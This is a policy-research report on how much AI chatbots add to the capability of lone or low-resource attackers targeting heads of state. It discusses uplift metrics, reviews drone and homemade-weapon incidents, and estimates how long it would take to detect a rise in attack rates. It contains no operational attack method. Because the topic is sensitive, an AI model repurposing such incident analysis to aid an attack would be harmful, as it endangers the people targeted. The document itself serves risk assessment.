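# Assessing the uplift AI gives to low-resource attackers against political leaders

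## What the question is and what uplift means

This report is about how much an AI system adds to what someone with few resources could already do to threaten a head of state or government. A person acting alone may have only a few hundred dollars and an internet connection, while a foreign intelligence service can spend years on a plot and hire whoever it needs. In recent years, lone attackers and small groups have turned to commercial drones, homemade weapons and other cheap technology, and some people planning violence have put questions to AI chatbots.

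How much an AI system helps an attacker depends as much on the attacker and the other tools available as on the system. A chatbot's clear explanation adds little if a web search turns up the same one, but even a mediocre chatbot could add a good deal for somebody who would otherwise have got nowhere. Researchers call this added ability *uplift*, and they have mostly studied it for dangers other than attacks on political leaders. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, planned to test AI systems for misuse in two areas: chemical and biological capabilities, and offensive cyber capabilities. Attacks on leaders involve a different kind of target and often a different kind of attacker, and both differences affect how well the existing definitions apply.

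### Who counts as a low-resource attacker

A low-resource attacker is a lone person or small group with little money, training or organisation and no state support. This excludes state services, armies and well-funded militias, which can hire the expertise that a chatbot might replace. Evidence about their use of chatbots is therefore a poor guide to what a person working alone would gain.

The nearest established category is the lone-actor terrorist. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Bakker and de Roy van Zuijdewijn, 2015) describes a workshop in The Hague where academics and practitioners tried to define the term. Their working definition covers a single perpetrator or small cell who acts without direct support in planning, preparing or carrying out the attack. Others may inspire the decision to act but do not direct it. Some participants wanted to count only individuals, because they thought group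 processes play a large part in how people come to violence, and a person without peers must come to it some other way. Others cared more about detection and wanted to include small cells, because two or three plotters may communicate with the outside world as little as one does. The broader definition fits a question about resources better, since two friends without money or training are in much the same position as one person.

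The workshop's definition also requires that the attacker aim to influence a wider audience and not act purely for personal material gain. This test of motive isn't useful here, because the question about AI is the same whether someone attacks a prime minister over a private grievance or for an ideology. The two kinds of attacker are also hard to separate, according to *The Future of UK Counterterrorism*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, carried by WiredGov. It describes lone actors and small groups of peers as often more like the perpetrators of non-ideological violence than like an al-Qaeda cell.

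A lone attacker does not necessarily lack resources. One workshop participant gave the example of a fighter who returns from a foreign war with military training and then plans an attack without help. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that assessments of AI misuse routinely leave such differences unstated, and proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang had cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction in mind, but the attributes apply well enough to attacks on political leaders. A low-resource attacker is short of money, organisation and infrastructure almost by definition, but may have plenty of time. Knowledge and technical skill can vary within the category.

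This matters for measurement because the same chatbot can help one person much more than another. A trained engineer may learn nothing new from it. A complete beginner may not gain much either. One practitioner interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, because they would not know how to work with it, but thought the same people might do better after six months of learning. Any figure for uplift therefore applies only to a particular kind of user at a particular time.

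### Why leaders are an unusual target

Heads of state and government are few, have professional protection, and must appear in public for their work. Skill at one part of an attack may make little difference, because guards and police still stand between the attacker and the target. Attacks on leaders are rare because there are so few leaders, so a change in the danger would be slow to show up in counts of attacks.

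The potential harm also differs from that of a biological weapon, where the fear is mass casualties. An attack on a leader could kill one person and still change a country. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) estimates how large such changes have been, using a dataset of assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. Because assassins tend to strike in troubled places, simply comparing countries that lost a leader with countries that did not would be misleading. The study instead compares successful attempts with failed ones, on the assumption that luck plays a large part in whether an attempt succeeds. A country whose autocrat was killed was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived an attempt. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts. The political effect depends heavily on the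 type of government, though, and a History News Network article is headlined *Harvard economist says assassinations have little effect in democracies*. An attack on an elected leader is no less serious a crime for that, but it would be wrong to assume that every such death changes a country's history.

### Uplift, baseline and counterfactual

*Hit or Miss?* uses failed assassination attempts to estimate what would have happened in the same country had the leader lived, which nobody can observe. Assessing AI uplift poses the same difficulty, and four terms help clarify it.

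*Uplift* is how much access to an AI system increases a person's ability to do a task. The *baseline* is what the same person could do without that system, using the tools already available. The *marginal contribution* is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the result with the system and Y₀ is the baseline. There is uplift when this difference is above zero. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the system had not been available.

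What a person could do without AI (the baseline) can differ from what they would have done without it (the counterfactual). Suppose a person could have found some information by searching the web for an afternoon, but would have lost interest after ten minutes, and a chatbot supplies it at once. The chatbot has hardly changed the person's ability, but they now have information they would otherwise have given up on finding. Measurements of ability can miss this effect, which works through patience and motivation.

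Nobody can watch the same person do a task for the first time both with and without AI. As *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains, researchers instead have to compare groups of people and estimate the average difference AI makes. That average can be near zero even when some participants gain a lot, because others do worse. A real attacker has no comparison group, so even investigators who recover every message the attacker sent to a chatbot have to infer what the attacker would have managed without it.

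Suppose a hundred novice cooks each try to make a soufflé with an AI assistant, and 60 succeed. The assistant's benefit depends on what they would have had in its place. The numbers below are invented.

| What the cooks would otherwise have | Successes without the assistant | Successes with it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 60 | 55 | 12 |
| A recipe book | 40 | 60 | 20 | 1.5 |
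| A search engine | 50 | 60 | 10 | 1.2 |

The assistant and the soufflés are the same in every row, so someone could make the assistant look powerful by quoting the first row or dismiss it by quoting the last. Most people have a search engine, so the last row is usually the fairest comparison. An assistant can still do some things better than a search engine. The AI Safety Institute pointed out in 2024 that chatbots can coach users and help them troubleshoot, for example by explaining why a soufflé collapsed.

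The last two columns of the table can also give different impressions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio as the main measure, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. The ratio works across tasks that have different units, but when the baseline is tiny, a large ratio can go with a small difference. For example, a rise from one success in a thousand to five in a thousand is a ratio of 5 but a difference of only 0.4 percentage points. When the baseline is zero, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that the system has given someone a wholly new ability. That warning is reasonable, but it is the same whether the new success rate is 1% or 90%. Since a low-resource attacker's chance of success against a guarded leader may start out very low, it seems wise to report both the ratio and the difference.

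Choosing the baseline gets harder once AI tools are in wide use. One option is to compare a new model with the models people can already use, instead of with web search. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that total risk can keep climbing if each release only has to look safe next to the last one. If five successive models each improve a novice's performance by 10% over the model before, no single step looks alarming, yet with the fifth model the novice performs 61% better than at the start (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). One practitioner in the study by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Keeping an old baseline that no longer describes how anybody works leads to the opposite mistake, which is crediting a new model with help that people already get elsewhere.

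The right comparison depends on who is asking. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it adds beyond the models already available. A protection service that wants to know how AI has changed its job needs to compare what attackers can do with AI to what they could do without any. The two answers may differ greatly and both be correct.

### The trouble with the word "uplift"

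*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes that AI access makes people better at the task. It prefers "treatment effect", the ordinary scientific term for a difference that may be positive, negative or zero. The paper also lists conflicting uses of "uplift". Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, apply it to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK institute's definition is about bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one version of a model to the next, rather than for changes in human performance.

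Paskov and colleagues keep the phrase "human uplift study" because it has become standard, but call it a misnomer, since some of these studies find no improvement. A decline is also possible. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute warned that chatbots were often wrong and might leave a novice less capable than before, though the models have improved a great deal since. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends describing how an AI system changes what people do instead of testing statistically whether uplift occurred.

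This report uses the term "uplift" because companies and governments do, although "treatment effect" is better in principle. A study may find no uplift, since AI's marginal contribution can be zero or negative.

### Four claims that need different evidence

News reports and policy arguments about AI and political violence can slide between four claims:

1. An attacker used AI.
2. An AI system answered a harmful request.
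3. AI made the attacker more able.
4. AI raised the overall danger.

Chat records or a court finding can show that an attacker used AI, but not, by themselves, that the AI helped. The attacker may have asked about something unrelated, received a refusal, or ignored the answer.

Researchers can run a compliance test on an AI system by sending it a set of harmful requests and counting how many it answers. Vaccaro and colleagues want the field to ask whether a model meaningfully increases the harm its users can do, rather than whether it ever produces dangerous content. They criticise red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model, because it stops once the output appears. It doesn't establish whether anyone could have acted on the output or found it elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives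 an example from biology, where language models could produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens but the same information was on the public internet. A model that refused every harmful request could still provide some uplift, because people can become more capable through answers to ordinary questions.

Showing that AI made an attacker more able requires comparison with a baseline, as in human uplift trials. Even a convincing trial would not settle whether the overall danger has risen. Kapoor and colleagues, writing about models that anyone can download, say that an analyst making this broader claim should first identify the attackers and their resources, how much risk already existed, and which defences were in place. Only then can the analyst judge what the models add and how easily defenders could respond, and the analyst should state the assumptions behind all of it. They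 give fraudulent email as an example of a harmless increase, because AI may help a criminal to write one, but the filters that catch such emails work whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Six of the seven published analyses of misuse that they checked against their list were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that none of the six was enough on its own to show an increase in risk to society, but did not conclude that the six were wrong.

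Existing defences for political leaders include bodyguards, police and threat assessment, which means identifying people who may be moving towards violence and judging how dangerous they are. An attacker who gets better at one stage of a plan may still fail at a later one. The expected number of successful attacks is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Uplift measures changes in the chance of success, not in the number of attempts. Attempts could rise if chatbots encouraged people who would otherwise have done nothing, or fall if people revealed their intentions by asking for help. The overall danger could therefore rise or fall even if measured uplift were zero.

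## Attacks and plots using commercial drones and other cheap technology

Since 2013, small drones have come close to several heads of government, and prosecutors have accused people of planning to use drones to kill other heads of government. Most of the incidents in this section happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are evidence of the baseline, meaning what attackers could do without AI chatbots. Any signs of AI use should appear in the later incidents.

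The facts are much clearer in some of these cases than in others. A few ended in a confession and an open trial. One ended in convictions that human rights bodies reject, and in others the only public account comes from the police or a government.

### Two protests, in Dresden and Tokyo

On 15 September 2013, a small camera drone came down about two metres from the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, at an open-air campaign rally in Dresden. According to Arab News' *Rough landing* (2013), police said that a 23-year-old man had flown it to take photographs he hoped to sell. Officers told him to land it, and he apparently did so very hastily. They detained him briefly, concluded that neither he nor the drone posed any danger, and let him go.

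The Pirate Party, a small party that campaigned for internet freedom and open government, gave a different explanation. Its deputy chairman says in the South China Morning Post's *Drone crash-lands in front of Angela Merkel in Pirate party protest* that the party wanted Merkel and her defence minister to feel what it is like to be watched by a drone. The party was also protesting against a cancelled spy-drone project that had cost more than €500 million. The two explanations may not conflict, since a man could fly a drone for a party and also hope to sell the pictures. Nobody meant to hurt Merkel in either explanation.

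The drone in Tokyo caused more alarm. On 22 April 2015, officials found it on the roof of the prime minister's office with a bottle of slightly radioactive sand attached. An official showing new employees round the building reportedly spotted it (Yamaguchi, 2015). Shinzo Abe, then prime minister, was travelling at the time. Two days later Yasuo Yamamoto, an unemployed 40-year-old from Fukui, a region with many nuclear reactors, turned himself in. He said he had flown the drone to protest against the government's nuclear energy policy. The sand came from Fukushima, where reactors had melted down in 2011, and its radiation was too weak to harm anyone.

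At his trial Yamamoto admitted flying the drone but denied committing a crime, and his lawyers argued that the flight was a lawful protest. In February 2016 the Tokyo District Court convicted him and sentenced him to two years in prison, suspended for four years (The Japan Times, 2016). Prosecutors had sought three years. The judge found that he had endangered nobody but had clearly intended to disrupt the work of the office.

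These two cases are the best established in this section, because in each the police or a court identified the man responsible and his account of the facts was not seriously in doubt. Neither was an attack, but they are included because people worried about drone attacks often cite them, and because they are evidence of what someone with very little money could do a decade ago.

A drone accident can look like an attack at first. In January 2015 an off-duty US intelligence employee lost control of a drone, which crashed in the White House grounds. A count of "drone incidents" near leaders will include accidents and protests as well as attempts to kill, so it is a poor measure of the danger.

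### Caracas, 2018

On 4 August 2018, explosions disrupted a military ceremony in Caracas where Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, was speaking. One drone exploded in the air and injured a few guardsmen, and a second crashed into an apartment building, according to Free Malaysia Today's *3 jailed for drone attack on Venezuela's Maduro* (2022). Maduro and his wife were unhurt. CNN (2019) called it the first known attempt to kill a head of state with a drone bought from a retailer.

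At least three accounts exist of who was behind the attack. The government says that Colombia, the United States and the Venezuelan opposition planned it, which all three denied (Sequera, 2022, *Venezuela opposition leader sentenced to 8 years in prison*). Salvatore Lucchese, an anti-government activist and former municipal police chief, claimed in an interview that he had helped organise it with a loose association of militants known as the "resistance" (Reuters, *Ex-city police chief claims role in Venezuela drone attack*). An anonymous man then told CNN that he had been an organiser and that the group consisted of army defectors and others. He supplied videos to support his story.

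The second and third accounts could both be partly true, since army defectors may have joined a loose network of activists. But people who claim credit for an attack on an unpopular president have reason to exaggerate their part, and Maduro's government had reason to blame its enemies.

Venezuelan courts convicted 17 people in August 2022, sentencing twelve to 30 years and the other five to between five and 24 years. Three more people were sentenced in December 2022. Some of the convictions are disputed. The family of Juan Requesens, a former opposition lawmaker sentenced to eight years for conspiracy, denies that he was involved, and the opposition leader Juan Guaidó called his detention a form of persecution. The family of a National Guard general sentenced to 16 years also says that he is innocent.

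Amnesty International (2023) examined some of these convictions and found very little evidence to support them. María Auxiliadora Delgado and her husband, Juan Carlos Marrufo, each received 30 years. The evidence against them included phone calls from 2017 and a trip to the Dominican Republic that began four months after the attack. Amnesty International concluded that the authorities had really imprisoned the couple because Delgado's brother, a retired serviceman living in the United States, was a suspect.

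Emirlendris Benítez, a trader who had never been politically active, was travelling with her partner the day after the attack when police stopped their car and arrested everyone in it. She too was sentenced to 30 years. The court's judgment relied on the fact that she had accompanied her partner, whom the authorities accused of helping the attackers leave the country, and did not state what she had contributed to the attack. She says that officers tortured her while she was pregnant, and she has needed a wheelchair since. The United Nations Working Group on Arbitrary Detention has called her detention arbitrary, along with those of Delgado and Marrufo. A UN fact-finding mission has described a pattern in which senior Venezuelan officials publicly accuse someone and then present illegally obtained confessions as proof.

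In August 2026, after Maduro had lost power, the Venezuelan government freed 131 prisoners. Ávila (2026) reports in *Torture, broken families and years behind bars* that they included people imprisoned over the "Drone Case". Benítez was among them, and Infobae's *Quién es Emirlendris Benítez, la ex presa política venezolana* (2026) links her release to an amnesty law. An amnesty frees people without deciding whether they were rightly convicted, so it does not show who carried out the attack.

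Drones very likely exploded near the ceremony and injured people. The convictions are poor evidence of who was responsible, and therefore of how much money, training or outside help the attackers had. This is a problem because people cite Caracas more often than any other case as proof that a few amateurs with a shop-bought drone can threaten a president.

### Baghdad, 2021

On 7 November 2021, a drone carrying explosives struck the Baghdad residence of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi. He survived, but the blast injured several of his guards. The Iraqi government called the attack an assassination attempt.

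The attack came shortly after parties close to Iran lost many seats in an election and disputed the result. Nobody claimed responsibility, and suspicion fell on Iran-backed militias. Some militia leaders dismissed the accusation or suggested that the government had staged the incident. Investigators presented preliminary findings later that month but did not publicly name the culprits.

This case has no verdict, not even a disputed one like that in Caracas. It matters here mainly because the suspects were Iraq's larger militias, which had fighters, money and foreign support. If one of them was responsible, the attack is not evidence of what a person acting alone could do.

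### Two alleged plots, in Antwerp and Washington

On 9 October 2025, Belgian federal prosecutors announced that police had detained three people in Antwerp over a suspected jihadist plot to attack politicians. Belgium's foreign minister said that the prime minister, Bart De Wever, had been a target. Two young men now face trial. *Proces młodych dżihadystów w Antwerpii* (2026), from Aktualności.BE, a Polish-language news site in Belgium, reports that the trial is due to open on 8 December 2026. Prosecutors accuse the men of planning a drone attack on targets including De Wever and the Dutch politician Geert Wilders.

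No attack took place, so much depends on what the men intended and how far they had got. A trial can test both, and may also reveal what was on their phones and computers, where any evidence of chatbot use would be. The publicly reported accusation concerns a drone and does not mention AI.

The alleged Washington plot was larger. On 14 June 2026, the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), a mixed martial arts company, held a show at the White House. Law enforcement officials had learned of a possible threat four days earlier, and agents arrested five people around the weekend of the event. By 22 June, seven people faced charges, according to ABC News' *7 people now face charges in plot targeting UFC event* (2026).

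Eight men were then indicted in Ohio on 9 July, the Associated Press reported in *8 men indicted in planned drone and sniper attack on White House* (Smyth and Tucker, 2026). The charges are conspiracy to provide material support to terrorists, which carries a maximum sentence of 15 years, and conspiracy to commit murder on federal territory and to murder a federal official, which carries a maximum of life. Prosecutors allege that the group wanted to kill Donald Trump, Vice President JD Vance, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, the businessman Elon Musk and others. The defendants include a 19-year-old from Ohio and a 21-year-old from West Virginia. Officials say members of the group believed fringe conspiracy theories and hoped to destabilise the government.

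All of this is still allegation, and the defence has not yet presented its case. According to a federal affidavit, one defendant described a plan to investigators, but this is the government's account of what he said. Smyth and Tucker also note that the court records leave it unclear how close the group came to being able to carry out the plan. That uncertainty matters for judging capability, because eight people can commit a serious crime by agreeing on an attack even if they had little chance of succeeding.

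The men allegedly communicated with one another through online chat groups and forums. Smyth and Tucker's account does not mention AI.

### Attacks without drones

Attackers have also used cheap or homemade technology other than drones. On 8 July 2022, Tetsuya Yamagami shot and killed former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe with a homemade gun at a campaign event in Nara. Police arrested him at the scene. Yamagami blamed the Unification Church, a religious group, for his family's financial ruin and believed that Abe had ties to it.

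Yamagami pleaded guilty to murder, so his trial was largely about the sentence and the remaining charges. His lawyers asked for 20 years and argued that the firearms law in force at the time did not cover the type of weapon he used. The Nara District Court rejected that argument and sentenced him to life in prison, as reported in JURIST's *Japan court gives life sentence to former prime minister assassin* (2026).

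Abe's killing is the only case in this section in which a leader or former leader died, and the facts are well established. It is also a fairly clear example of a low-resource attack. Yamagami acted alone, without a state or an organisation behind him, though he had served in Japan's navy years before. He killed Abe almost five months before ChatGPT was released, so the baseline chance of such an attack succeeding without help from chatbots is not zero. It may still be low, because one success doesn't show how many other people wanted to do something similar and gave up or failed.

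Nine months later, on 15 April 2023, Ryuji Kimura, a 24-year-old man, threw an explosive device towards the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, at a campaign event in Wakayama. Kishida was unhurt, and two other people had minor injuries. The main dispute at Kimura's trial was over his intent. His lawyers said that he had wanted attention and had not meant to kill anyone, but the Wakayama District Court rejected this and in February 2025 sentenced him to ten years for attempted murder and other offences. ChatGPT had been available for four and a half months at the time of the attack, but AI had no reported part in the case.

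Most people who attack leaders use conventional weapons. The attempts on Donald Trump in July and September 2024 and in April 2026, for example, all involved ordinary firearms.

### Which attackers had few resources?

Yamagami and Kimura fit the definition of a low-resource attacker well enough. Several of the other cases are harder to place.

An attack with a cheap device may still come from a well-resourced attacker. Armies and intelligence services also buy inexpensive drones, both to save money and because a common product can be hard to trace to its user. The cost of the equipment used in Baghdad would therefore be little help in identifying who sent it. The suspects were militias, which the definition excludes if they are well funded, so it seems best to leave Baghdad out when estimating what individuals can do.

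When Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky flew to Dublin in December 2025, the crew of an Irish naval vessel reported several drones near the route of his plane, which landed safely. Some Irish politicians suspected Russia, but no public finding has established who flew the drones or why. The aim may have been to endanger Zelensky, to watch or intimidate him, or something unrelated. The incident should not count as a plot by amateurs, because a state operation would have nothing to do with low-resource attackers, and a hobbyist's flight may not have been an attack.

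In April 2026, Madagascar's authorities claimed that there had been a plot against the country's leadership. Governments do face real plots and are often the first to know of them, but such an accusation can also help a government discredit or imprison its opponents, and the trials over Caracas are a reason for caution. Until a court with some independence has examined the evidence, the claim is too weak to support any conclusion about what people with few resources can do.

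The Caracas attackers may or may not count as low-resource, depending on which account is correct. The government says foreign states were involved, which would exclude the attackers under the definition. Lucchese describes them as loosely organised activists, who would probably qualify. In the account CNN heard, some were former soldiers, who would resemble the returning foreign fighter that a participant described at the workshop in The Hague.

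The eight men in the UFC case are borderline too, if the allegations are true. There is no sign that a state backed them, but prosecutors say they had gathered money and equipment since May, trained together, and sorted members into tiers by how much risk each had agreed to take. That would make them more organised than two friends with a shared grievance, though far less organised than a militia. The two men in Antwerp seem to fit the definition better, if no terrorist organisation was directing them.

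The table gives these judgements, together with whether each incident came before or after the release of ChatGPT. Some of the classifications are debatable.

| Incident | Is it established who did it? | Low-resource attacker? | ChatGPT available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden, 2013 | Yes | Few resources, but not an attack | No |
| Tokyo, 2015 | Yes, by a court | Few resources, but not an attack | No |
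| Caracas, 2018 | Disputed, despite convictions | Depends on which account is true | No |
| Baghdad, 2021 | No | Probably not | No |
| Killing of Abe, 2022 | Yes, by a court | Yes | No |
| Attack on Kishida, 2023 | Yes, by a court | Yes | Yes |
| Antwerp, 2025 | Not yet, trial pending | Probably, if the allegations are true | Yes |
| Dublin, 2025 | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Madagascar, 2026 | No, government claim | Unknown | Yes |
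| Washington, 2026 | Not yet, indictment only | Borderline, if the allegations are true | Yes |

### Do cheap drones lower the barrier?

Analysts were already arguing in 2013 that commercial drones had made leaders easier to threaten. After the Dresden incident, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warned that it should cause alarm if anyone could fly an unauthorised aircraft so close to a head of government, and urged security teams to update their procedures. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2013), a US think tank, also treated the landing as more than a joke, contrasting Merkel's bewildered smile with her defence minister's icy expression.

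If "barrier" means the cost of getting a small aircraft, it has clearly fallen. The man in Dresden was 23 and, according to police, wanted to sell some photographs. Yamamoto was unemployed. Neither needed an organisation, and neither could have done the same thing so cheaply a generation earlier.

But the two protesters did not try to hurt anyone, and the judge in Tokyo found that Yamamoto had put nobody in danger, so their cases cannot show that a person with equally few resources could have carried out an attack. The Caracas case comes closest, but the attackers there may have included former soldiers. In the two alleged plots since then, police made arrests before anything happened, so nobody knows how the plans would have turned out. The argument that drones have made assassination easier therefore combines cheap access from one set of cases with harmful intent from another. An attacker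 could have both, and a protection service would be foolish to ignore that possibility, but the public cases do not show how likely it is.

As with chatbots, the effect of drones also depends on what attackers would have done without them. The group accused over the UFC event had allegedly collected firearms as well as drones. If such a group would have attempted an attack anyway, the availability of drones changed its plan but did not create the threat. If people took part because drones were available, drones added to the number of attempts. The indictment does not establish which is closer to the truth, and perhaps no evidence could.

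Some early responses warned against overreacting. The FAS commentary questioned whether lawmakers could sensibly specify which small aircraft the public may fly at a campaign rally. Members of the task force that the Japanese government set up after the rooftop incident cautioned against excessive restrictions on a growing industry. Japan still tightened its rules. A revised aviation law, in effect from December 2015, banned flights near airports and over densely populated areas without permission, with fines of up to ¥500,000. Such rules may do little to deter someone already prepared to commit murder, but they can reduce the number of careless and playful flights, which may make it easier for police to recognise a dangerous one.

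This technology matters to an assessment of AI mainly because it changes the baseline. An attacker in 2026 can buy equipment that was not on sale in 2006, but may also face laws and defences that did not exist then. Comparing an attacker who has a chatbot and a drone with one who has neither would credit the chatbot with whatever the drone added.

### How little of this involves AI

The list contains only six drone incidents near or directed at leaders over 13 years, excluding the unexplained drones in Ireland and the claim from Madagascar. Two were protests, two were attacks that the intended targets survived, and two were alleged plots that ended in arrests. Adding the attacks on Abe and Kishida brings the total to eight incidents and one death of a current or former leader. The list includes only cases that became prominent. Police may have stopped other plots without publicity, and some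 people may have given up before anybody noticed them.

The accounts above do not describe any use of AI by the people responsible in any of the eight cases. This is limited evidence, because five of the cases took place before ChatGPT existed. The other three are the attack on Kishida and the alleged plots in Antwerp and Washington, and two of those have not been tried. Investigators do not always publish what they find on a suspect's phone, and until recently they may not have thought to look for conversations with a chatbot. The accused did use a chatbot in some other plots, including the Windsor Castle intrusion of 2021, but those plots did not involve drones.

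The five earlier incidents are still useful because the people behind them acted without ChatGPT or anything like it. Any claim that a chatbot has made such acts possible has to account for what those people managed to do without one. The incidents cannot provide a success rate, since nobody knows how many others would have tried with the same means, or how many tried and failed without being noticed.

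## How often leaders are attacked, and what small numbers can show

Attacks on leaders are so rare that the yearly count varies a lot by chance, which makes it hard to tell from it whether AI has made attacks more common. Counting attacks is still appealing because it doesn't require knowing what any attacker asked a chatbot.

### The record since 1875

*Hit or Miss?*, which compares successful assassination attempts with failed ones, provides the most useful long-run count. Jones and Olken searched for publicly reported attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004 and found 298, of which 59 killed the leader. That is about 2.3 attempts a year and one death every 2.2 years, with about one attempt in five succeeding. For their main comparison, they kept only attempts in which the attacker actually used a weapon. This makes sense because the study relies on luck deciding whether the leader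 dies, and luck has less to do with the outcome when police arrest a plotter beforehand.

The move toward democracy that followed the killing of an autocrat lasted well beyond the first year, while the killing of a democratic leader was followed by no comparable change. The effect on war seems to depend on how much fighting there already was. A leader's death tended to intensify a small-scale conflict, but there was some evidence that it hastened the end of a major war. The findings on war are weaker than those on democracy.

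A failed attempt may itself change a country, for instance by giving a dictator an excuse for a crackdown. Part of the difference in outcomes between successful and failed attempts would then come from the failures. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, which accompanies a study of coups, tracks how far dictators held power personally before and after failed assassination attempts. On average, their personal power fell sharply at first and then slowly rose, which is some evidence that dictators do not routinely use failed attempts to seize more control.

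### Why every count is uncertain

Other counts range from 18 incidents to 7,457, mainly because researchers differ on which targets and acts to include. The Violence Project's *Presidential Assassinations*, a database from a US research centre, lists 18 attacks on American presidents and presidential candidates since 1835. The *Data Bank of Assassinations (1948-1967)* lists 409 events in 20 years, but it includes plots that never reached an attempt, and targets such as trade union leaders and heads of religious movements. The CTC, a terrorism research centre at the US military academy at West Point, found 758 attacks on people active in politics between 1946 and early 2013, counting only attacks in which somebody died. *Assassinations Dataset V1.0* (Sticha, Verdeja and colleagues, 2022) has the largest count, 7,457. It combines news articles with existing databases and includes failed attempts.

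None of the larger totals shows how often people attack heads of government. The closest newer equivalent to the Jones and Olken data is the dataset by Chin and colleagues that the coup study uses, but it covers only dictatorships. Chin and colleagues count an attempt whenever someone takes "concrete illegal actions" to kill the leader in office. That could include someone the police caught while still preparing, a case Jones and Olken would have left out of their main comparison. Chin and colleagues also count an attempt that forms part of a coup as a coup.

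The total also depends on who counts as a leader. Jones and Olken count attempts on leaders in office. An updated version of their list would therefore omit three attacks that a protection service would want to count: the killing of Shinzo Abe, who had stepped down, and the two attempts on Donald Trump in 2024, when he was a candidate.

Attack counts also leave out plots that collapse beforehand, whether because police step in or for some other reason. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023) call this "plot attrition", and the public may never hear about these plots. In *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, they examine jihadism in Europe and find that common research designs can give different results depending on whether foiled plots are included. Adjusting for the capability of a country's security services does not fix the problem, so they recommend using data on plots where it exists.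 The same problem applies to attacks on leaders. If police became better at stopping plots while the number of plots grew, the number of attacks could stay flat or fall.

Counting plots introduces a different error, because governments sometimes announce attacks that may not have happened. In December 2025 Russia's foreign minister said that Ukraine had tried to attack a residence of Vladimir Putin with drones. Volodymyr Zelensky called this a fabrication meant to undermine peace talks (Hallam, Hubenko and Tamsut, 2025, *Russia says Ukraine attacked Putin's residence, Kyiv denies*). Russia said there were 91 drones and gave US officials what it said was evidence, but the CIA assessed that Ukraine had not targeted the residence, the Kyiv Independent reported. A researcher who counted every attempt announced by a government would have added this one to the 2025 total.

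### How long a rise would take to detect

Suppose, though, that someone had a perfect count. How many years of it would they need in order to notice a rise?

The simplest assumption is that attempts happen independently and at a steady average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. If the rate is *a* attempts a year, the expected number over *n* years is *an*, and the actual number will typically be higher or lower by about √(*an*) because of chance.

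A useful test has to avoid two mistakes. The first is a false alarm, so the researcher sets a bar that an unchanged rate would clear only 5% of the time, at about *an* + 1.645√(*an*). The second is missing a real rise. If the rate has in fact gone up to *b*, the count has an 80% chance of exceeding *bn* − 0.84√(*bn*). The test is good enough once this second quantity is as large as the first, and solving for *n* gives the number of years needed:

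*n* = (1.645√*a* + 0.84√*b*)² ÷ (*b* − *a*)²

With a baseline of 2.3 attempts a year, a 50% increase would raise the rate to 3.45. The formula then gives 4.06² ÷ 1.15², or about 12 years. The table shows the same calculation for other increases and for deaths of leaders, which have averaged 0.45 a year.

| Increase in the yearly rate | Years to detect it in attempts | Years to detect it in deaths |
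|---|---|---|
| 10% | 280 | 1,400 |
| 25% | 46 | 235 |
| 50% | 12 | 63 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 3.5 | 18 |

In the four years since ChatGPT's release, an unchanged rate would have produced about nine attempts, and there would have to be at least 15 for the test to detect a rise. If the rate had risen by half on the day of release, the expected number would be about 14, so the test would more likely than not miss the rise. The test would probably detect an immediate doubling by now, but only if the count used the same definition as the baseline. The incidents in the previous section cannot be used for that count because they are mostly drone cases that became prominent.

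These waiting times are probably too short. They are calculated as if the baseline were known exactly, but it is an average over 130 years that ended in 2004. Comparing the years since AI arrived with an equally long period before would avoid relying on that old average, but detecting a doubling would then take about 8 years, and detecting a 50% increase about 27. Attempts also cluster, since one attack may inspire another and some leaders attract several. If clustering made the variance of the yearly counts twice what the Poisson assumption implies, every waiting time in the table would double.

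The world has many more independent states than it had in 1875, however, so today's baseline may well be above 2.3 attempts a year. At five a year, detecting a 50% rise would take about six years by the formula.

The number of recent attacks in the United States is, on its own, weak evidence that they share a common cause. Three of the 18 incidents in The Violence Project's database fall between July 2024 and April 2026, compared with a long-run average of about one a decade. Raleigh (2026), who founded ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world, said that the third attempt on Trump pointed to a broader escalation, which may be right. But if 18 attacks were scattered at random over the whole period since 1835, there would be about a one in six chance of finding three that close together somewhere in the record. All three recent attacks targeted Trump, which is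 some reason to suspect a common cause.

Research on war has run into the same difficulty. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examines whether the decades since 1945 have been more peaceful. A large war, meaning one in the top quarter by battle deaths, began about every 6 years between 1823 and 1939 but only about every 13 years between 1940 and 2003. This drop may be due to chance, since 62% of simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed contained a stretch at least as peaceful. The current pattern would have to last roughly another century to be statistically significant. Attempts on leaders are more common than large wars, so a change in their rate would take less time to detect, but a real change of moderate size could still go unnoticed for a long time.

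### Looking for uplift in the totals

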